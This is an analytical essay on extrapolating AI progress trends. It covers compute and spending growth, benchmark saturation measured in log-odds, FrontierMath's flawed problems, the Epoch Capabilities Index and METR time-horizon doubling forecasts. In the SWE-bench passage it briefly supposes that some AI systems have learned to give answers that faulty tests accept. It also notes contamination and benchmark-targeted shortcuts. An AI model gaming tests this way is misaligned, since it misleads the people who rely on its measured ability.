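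| Steps ahead (with m = 10) | h + h²/m | Share due to a mistaken drift | Typical error if K = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9% | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 33% | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | factor of 2.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 67% | factor of 3.2 |

When a forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past, most of its error comes from uncertainty about the trend. This makes the Golden Rule's warning about long forecasts from short histories more precise. Under this model, though, the remedy is to widen the forecast range and leave the central forecast unchanged.

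In practice, forecasters have to estimate K from the same few data points. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises 7.5 to about 9.6 in the example. The correction only works when m is greater than 3. OpenAI's three capacity figures give just two yearly changes, so they provide almost no information about how wrong the extrapolation might be.

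### How extrapolation did on other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the data available at a given point in the past and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

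The two laws did about equally well because production of almost every technology had grown exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fixed percentage fall every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

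Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The 2030 range is wide enough to include solar power becoming almost free or hardly getting cheaper.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk in a similar way. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of prices. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs, which the simplest version of the model ignores. Doubling the variance widens the range in the price example from 14–31 to about 12–37. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress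 was slightly slower than forecast. The errors kept shrinking as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16.

This is good evidence that technological trends persist, but the choice of technologies favors the method. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and used the full cost series to remove 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to remove. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The record therefore supports extrapolating a steady improvement that is already under way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a new technology will start to improve.

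Forecasters can underestimate progress when they refuse to continue a trend, as happened with solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall each year between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The projected rates averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall in cost, compared with an actual fall of 80%. Solar costs have fallen by roughly 10% a year over several decades, and a forecaster who assumed that rate would have predicted a 65% fall, which is still too cautious but much closer than any of the 2,905 projections.

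The modelling teams call their figures projections and don't intend them as forecasts. Many of them also used Wright's law, so they did take the trend into account. They added limits on how fast solar power could spread and "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Without such limits, their models would have shown solar plants being built at an implausible speed. But actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports using them.

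Expert forecasts have also been wrong in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Continuing the trend would have helped there too, because costs were rising.

These tests cover costs, mostly of products that got cheaper by a few per cent a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the technology closest to AI's pace is DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year on average. Its progress was also extremely erratic, with a K of 0.83. A trend forecast based on ten yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of almost 10 after five years. A no-change forecast would be far worse, because the trend implies a 67-fold fall over that period. More generally, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so a forecaster who extends a steep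 AI trend should expect large errors.

### When a trend deserves trust

A trend is more trustworthy if forecasters know what is causing it and can see that the cause is continuing. Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast for solar costs as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. If production growth slowed, Wright's law would predict slower cost reductions, but Moore's law would not. Production tends to rise with the research, investment and practice that directly make panels cheaper, so a forecaster who watches production has some chance of seeing the trend change before it appears in the price.

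Studying the causes of a trend can also reveal its limit. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has fluctuated without a trend for more than a century. Plants convert about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel bill. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the cost of coal power cannot fall very far. Unlike the floor costs in the solar models, this limit is based on measurements of the cost's components.

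The growth of nuclear power shows the risk of extrapolating a trend without such support. Way and colleagues point out that nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have recently, and then levelled off. Its growth would have looked like a good candidate for extrapolation, but nuclear power was not getting cheaper, whereas the newer technologies have become cheaper throughout their expansion.

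### What drives the trends in AI

AI developers improve their systems by training them with more computing power and by using that power more efficiently. Both have grown quickly, but researchers can measure computing power much better than efficiency.

The fivefold yearly growth in training computation is close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds. Part of the growth comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so these two figures account for nearly all the growth in computation, though they cover somewhat different periods. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending.

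Companies were still increasing their spending in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at around $650 billion for the year, up from $359 billion in 2025. Capital spending by these four companies and Oracle had been growing by 70% a year since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The capital spending totals include data centres for all purposes, so they are only a rough guide to spending on AI.

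The other driver is better software, meaning better algorithms and training data. Researchers measure it by how much less computation it takes each year to train a system to the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Combined with the fivefold growth in computation, this means developers' effective computing power grows about 50-fold a year, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold. After three years, the high end of that range is more than 15,000 times the low end.

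The choice of data accounts for some of this uncertainty. A widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, is about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from models released between 2023 and 2025. The newer figure also counts improvements made after a model's initial training, so acceleration does not explain the whole difference.

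The two drivers may not be independent either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 using small training runs. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in their smaller tests and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computation. If that pattern holds, slower growth in computation would also slow the measured progress in software, and a forecaster who assumed that software would keep improving at the same pace would be too optimistic. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used far less computation than real systems do and the result depends on extrapolating them by five orders of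 magnitude.

Knowing the drivers isn't enough to forecast capabilities. Epoch AI noted in the same article that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Someone forecasting from computation alone would have missed that improvement.

### Dating the end of an exponential

Any exponential trend that uses up money, energy or materials eventually ends. At 3.5-fold growth a year, for example, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years. The standard objection to extrapolating AI trends rests on this fact, but it applies equally to every year of a trend, including the years in which the trend continues, so it is useful in a forecast only with an estimate of when the trend will end.

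To estimate the limit on a trend, a forecaster needs to know which input is growing, how much of it could ever be available, and how much is already in use. Epoch AI's analysis of data-centre capacity gives rough figures for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

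Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have taken up the available supply, spending would have to more than double each year to keep their computing power growing fourfold a year, even with better chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the whole world economy produces today. So unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth, this trend has to slow well before then.

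With growth this fast, even a poor estimate of the limit gives a fairly precise date for reaching it. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the affordable maximum moves the date by less than two years. The solar modellers had a harder problem because costs changed more slowly. At a decline of 10% a year, a twofold error in the lowest possible cost moves the date by more than six years.

The limit on how much construction lenders will finance is harder to estimate than world output, and it could end the trend much sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Nearly $50 billion of debt financing followed, much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Investors were evidently willing to lend against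 revenue that didn't yet exist, but this doesn't show how much more they would lend.

AI progress would continue through a slowdown in spending. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could still improve the software. A forecaster who expects computing growth to slow around 2029 therefore has reason to expect slower progress after that date, but no particular reason to lower a forecast for 2027.

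Past data show little sign that a trend is about to end. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth, which is easy to mistake for noise, and by 50% it has halved. A quantity that starts out growing fivefold a year goes from 10% to 50% in less than a year and a half.

False alarms about slowdowns are also common. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the computing power of new chips has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. In a similar earlier lull, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the following generation.

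## Benchmark scores and how fast they reach their ceiling

No benchmark score can pass 100%, so a rising trend in scores has to flatten eventually. Scores on a hard benchmark tend to barely move at first, then climb quickly, then slow down near the top. This S-curve can appear even if the AI systems are improving at a steady pace.

The shape comes from the questions. Suppose a test has a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak system solves only the easy ones. As it improves, each step brings more of the middling questions within reach, until only the hardest are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with the equation

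score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1 and capability rises by one unit a year, starting four units below the difficulty, the yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The system improves by the same amount every year, but its score rises by 3 points in the first year and 23 in the fourth.

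Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend. The log-odds of a score p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Under the equation, the log-odds equal α(C − D), so they rise in a straight line whenever capability does. Log-odds have no ceiling, so a forecaster can keep extending the line, and the forecast will never exceed 100% when converted back into a percentage.

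On this scale, small gains at low scores are large steps. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, close to the 0.81 step from 10% to 20% and much larger than the 0.20 step from 10% to 12%. It is easy to treat a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. In October 2026, Todd admitted to not having fully appreciated the size of gains at low scores when making forecasts in early and mid-2025.

Log-odds also have weaknesses. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so the forecaster has to treat 25% as zero. Luck also matters more at the extremes. On a test of 300 problems, three more correct answers turn 1% into 2%, which in log-odds is as large a step as going from 33% to 50%. When every system scores near zero, the scores give little indication of how far away the steep part of the curve is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the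 newest benchmarks for this reason.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath shows how much these choices can matter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The best score was 2% when forecasters answered the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, raised it to 24%. It was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

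Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the score nine months later. The obvious measure of the trend is the change since the end of 2024, when the score was either 2% or 24%, depending on whether o3 counts.

| Method | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% |
| Straight line | 70% | 53% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 91% | 55% |

To get the 91%, note that the log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025, a gain of 3.52. Adding three-quarters of that gain, or 2.64, brings the log-odds to 2.26, which is 91%. If the starting point is 24% instead, the gain during 2025 is only 0.78, and the same calculation gives 55%.

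All five forecasts were too low, and the starting point mattered at least as much as the method. Switching from a straight line to log-odds raises the forecast by 21 points if the forecaster starts from 2%, but by only 2 points if they start from 24%. Starting from 2% instead of 24% raises the log-odds forecast by 36 points.

The log-odds forecast from 2% owes much of its accuracy to luck, so its success doesn't show that the method was right. The jump to 24% happened at the end of 2024, but starting from 2% counts it as progress made in 2025. A forecaster who started from the latest result would have done much worse. Forecasters would normally use a longer history to choose a rate, but FrontierMath only appeared in November 2024, and two scores a year apart give only one measurement of the trend.

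There was also good reason to be unsure about o3's FrontierMath score. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that the benchmark's lead mathematician was shocked by the score and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A little later, the post concluded that people had read too much into the score.

The scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives 2025 results for a set dated 28 February 2025, which is later than both of the starting scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports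 that the ranking of systems stayed similar but all scores were higher.

So part of the rise from 41% to 94% came from correcting the test. A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If no system could get credit for a faulty problem, the most anyone could score on the old version was 58%, and a score of 40.7% meant that the system had solved 70% of the sound problems. Rescaling the starting scores in the same way gives 3% and 41%. The forecasts for September 2026 then become 70% for no change, 98% or 85% for log-odds, and 92% for a straight line from the higher start. (A straight line from the lower start gives an impossible 120%.)

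The true correction was probably smaller, since systems may have got credit for some of the faulty problems, but it could still change which method looks best. On the published scores, only log-odds from 2% comes within 20 points of the result. On the rescaled scores, every method except no change and the impossible straight line comes within 10 points. FrontierMath is therefore good evidence against the no-change forecast but doesn't help much in choosing between ways of extending a trend.

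The errors had already misled people about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that AI systems had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for then-current systems. Since 42% of the problems turned out to have errors, many that looked too hard for AI may have been impossible for anyone to get marked correct.

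### How long benchmarks have lasted

Scores on other well-known benchmarks have also risen toward their ceilings, though not all at the same speed. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and its hardest subset is called Diamond. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub. Humanity's Last Exam collects expert-written questions from many subjects. The first two versions of ARC-AGI are visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and the third uses unfamiliar games without instructions.

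| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Reached 90% | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 20% (2020) | Dec 2025 | 98.5% (Sept 2026) |
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 44% | Dec 2023 | 92% (Sept 2024) |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 7% | Sept 2024 | 95% (Sept 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | Nov 2025 | 96.0% (Sept 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | Apr 2026 | 95.5% (June 2026) |
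| FrontierMath, main set | Nov 2024 | 2% | by Sept 2026 | 94% (Sept 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 9% | not yet | 59.0% without tools (June 2026), 65.0% with tools (Sept 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | by Sept 2026 | 95.0% (Sept 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | under 1% | disputed | 62.7% or 99.9% (Sept 2026) |

The June figures are from a table in R&D World (2026), and most of the September ones are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model. The MMLU and MATH scores are older because developers largely stopped reporting them once they were near the ceiling.

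Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that benchmarks saturate within one to three years. MMLU and MATH took slightly longer than that to reach 90%, GPQA took two years, and SWE-bench Verified took 20 months. The release date is a poor point to measure from because benchmarks start at different scores, so the apparent speedup in saturation may be misleading. SWE-bench Verified began at 33%, already on the steep part of its curve, whereas ARC-AGI-1 began much lower and took six years.

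Benchmarks also differ in the range of ability they cover. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to progress near that level and useless elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulty covers a wider range, but leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier. AI will seem to master a narrow-range test suddenly, even if its ability has improved gradually.

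Humanity's Last Exam is the exception in the table. Its best score with tools such as web search rose only from 64.7% in spring 2026 (Anthropic's Mythos Preview) to 65.0% in September (Fable 5.1). The remaining questions may be very hard, or many of them may be faulty. FrontierMath is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model, GPT-6 Astra. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explains that it scored 62.7% with the standard testing software. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI says its changes match real use better and do not specifically target the benchmark. Either choice of software is reasonable, but a forecasting question couldn't be resolved fairly without specifying which one counts. Even the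 lower score is up from below 1% about half a year earlier.

How testers handle refusals can matter just as much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards make it decline some scientific questions. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

### What a saturated benchmark proves

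The most common objection to benchmark evidence is that AI systems may have seen the questions before. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions and answers appear. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation partly to better systems and partly to test sets that have probably ended up in the training data.

OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known software flaws into working attacks, suggest how large this effect might be. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had been exposed to the older flaws, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the new flaws may also be harder. Even so, the 100% greatly overstated the model's skill at attacking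 new software.

The same results are also evidence of real progress. OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5% on the original test and 5.5% on the recent flaws, which neither model is likely to have seen. The newer model scored seven times as high on those recent flaws. A model's score can therefore be misleading because of exposure to test questions even when its improvement over an earlier model is real.

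FrontierMath raises a more specific suspicion because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, an additional set of research-level problems. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems whose solutions the company has.

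| Model and problem set (first version) | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the left-hand column should be clearly higher. It is lower in two of the three comparisons, and neither of the differences for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results. The held-back groups are small, so a modest advantage could go undetected. A better argument is that Anthropic, which has no such access, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026.

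Keeping a test private doesn't prevent every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who set the problem didn't know the paper existed. Finding the paper could be considered cheating or good research, but the problem was meant to test a different skill.

Developers can also raise a score by training systems on similar tasks, without using the benchmark's own questions. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements, and that some people have the job of raising scores on it. Ho and colleagues found some evidence of such specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.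 Such training does make systems better at the tested tasks, so a forecast of the benchmark score should take it into account, but using the score to forecast general ability leads to errors.

Faulty questions, by contrast, usually make systems look worse than they are. Separate analyses of SWE-bench Verified estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would imply a ceiling of 90% to 95%, yet the best score has reached 95.5%. Either the estimate was slightly too high, or some systems have learned to give the answers that faulty tests accept. In the second case, the last few points before the ceiling would measure something other than programming skill.

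The hardest objection to answer concerns which tasks become benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. Tasks that can be graded automatically are also well suited to training, since a developer can let a system try them thousands of times and reward the right answers. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are too hard today but might not be for long, because a test on which every system will score zero for a decade is of little use to them.

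For this reason, the base rate from past benchmarks applies well to new benchmarks built the same way, and a forecaster who expects one of these to take ten years to saturate needs a strong reason. It applies much less well to messy work with no answer key. The famous saturated benchmarks also don't represent all benchmarks. In the announcement that reported 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test.

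Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties because they have no known answers to leak. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (*AI in math*). A system has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch AI confirmed that the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first of those solutions appeared. Success on these problems can't come from memory or a lenient answer key, but the benchmark is still limited to problems that a computer can grade.

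### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend is hard to extend when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, because 40% on the new test may represent more ability than 95% on the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by putting many benchmarks on one scale (41 in the version described on Epoch AI's website).

The method works only if some systems have taken more than one test. Suppose system A scores 20% on an easy benchmark and system B scores 80%, which puts B 2.77 units ahead in log-odds. On a harder benchmark, B scores 10% and system C scores 50%, which puts C 2.20 units ahead of B. If both benchmarks have an α of 1, C is 4.97 units ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

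In real data, benchmarks differ in α and the comparisons never agree exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer. They found the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that together came closest to reproducing all the scores. Only differences in capability affect the predicted scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and fixed that benchmark's α at 1 to set the size of a unit. Epoch AI converts the results to more convenient numbers for the published index.

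The calculation uses no dates, so it doesn't assume steady progress. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), though Todd points to a faster trend since 2024. One year's rise is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The roughly linear trend supports using log-odds for individual benchmarks, since a linear rise in capability produces a linear rise in log-odds.

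The index also helps forecast scores on benchmarks with little history. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the score it expects at each value of the index. A forecaster can extend the index, which has years of data, and read the expected score off the curve. The estimates are least reliable for benchmarks where every system still scores near zero, and overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes the forecast too low.

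Ho and colleagues compared the scale with METR's time horizons to check whether it is meaningful beyond the tests used to build it. Capability on the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The comparison isn't fully independent, since time horizons also come from scores on well-defined tasks, but it shows that the scale captures more than the quirks of a single test.

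Systems with similar overall index values can still differ by subject. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index value of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On single-subject versions of the index, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but was behind in software engineering, with 164 against 167. A forecaster who cares about programming would do better to extrapolate the software engineering figures than the overall index.

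The index has no fixed maximum, but it can only measure progress while some of its benchmarks remain unsaturated, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones. It also inherits any bias that the benchmarks share. If developers train for well-defined, gradable tasks in general, combining 41 benchmarks made of such tasks will not reveal it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* leaves open the question of what the index measures. One suggestion is that much of the rise reflects systems' ability to reason coherently about longer texts. Nobody has yet found a way to convert index points into economic value.

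## When the rate of progress changes

Suppose something has doubled every seven months for years, but over the past year it has doubled every four months. A forecaster extending the trend could assume that the old rate will return, that the new rate will last, or that progress will keep speeding up. Forecasters face this choice with METR's time horizons, because the estimated doubling time has fallen by almost half since METR first published it.

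### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets six tries at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

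chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 83% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a five-hour task and 20% for a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is an hour and a quarter.

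Real agents perform less regularly than the curve predicts. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than a person would. METR records the times of people who are new to the problem, so someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

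To estimate a doubling time, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The uncertainty around the individual points has grown as the models have improved:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
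| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had thought progress that year could be even faster, with horizons reaching eight hours by August, but they did not.

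In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The answer depended on the starting year as well as the tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A forecaster could therefore have cited METR for any doubling time from three to six and a half months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. By then the estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months, almost exactly the 109 days in the table.

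Part of the speed-up in January came from a change in the task set. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better but probably gives a slightly different trend.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as their length increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes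 in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. The leading models therefore passed through this easier range in those two years, and any trend fitted from 2023 or 2024 includes it.

That doesn't explain all of the speed-up. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months, and that whole range is above the easy stretch. But starting from o3, released less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. With so few record-setting models, the choice of starting point can change the estimate by more than a month.

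### Four forecasts from one starting point

Opus 4.5 makes a convenient start, at roughly 5 hours in late November 2025. The end of 2026 is about 13 months later. A trend that doubles every seven months goes through 13/7 = 1.86 doublings in that time and reaches 5 × 2^1.86 = 18 hours. The other forecasts follow in the same way:

| Rule | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-month doubling, damped (φ = 0.9 a month) | 10 h | 11 h |
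| 7-month doubling | 18 h | 59 h |
| 4-month doubling | 48 h | 381 h |
| 3.6-month doubling | 61 h | 616 h |

The damping here applies to the number of doublings. It reduces thirteen months of growth to 6.7 months, just under one doubling, and keeps the forecast from ever rising above about 12 hours.

The highest forecast for the end of 2026 is six times the lowest, and for the end of 2027 it is more than 50 times the lowest. The forecast using the old seven-month rate reaches about 60 hours a full year later than the one using the 3.6-month rate.

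None of these rules allows for further acceleration. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast is then 67 hours instead of 48 for the end of 2026, and about 3,200 hours instead of 381 for the end of 2027. It becomes infinite in the spring of 2029, because infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total.

A system that could do everything people can do would not begin to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. To get there, the horizon would have to grow faster than any steady doubling. METR (2026) accepts this argument in a January note on the method's limits, but also warns that there is little data on how fast the doubling time is shrinking. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing that one parameter can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere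 from 2028 to 2050.

METR's measurements in 2026 were evidence against the damped trend. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, already above the damped trend's forecast for December and close to the highest value that trend would ever reach. The evidence is not conclusive, because the interval around the estimate starts at 5.3 hours.

The measurements could not show which of the other rules was most accurate. On 8 May 2026, when METR added its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The three undamped forecasts for the end of the year, 18, 48 and 61 hours, are all above that limit. The starting point was also uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 2 hours 50 minutes, the low end of its interval, every forecast in the table would be more than 40% lower.

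### Mixing the rules

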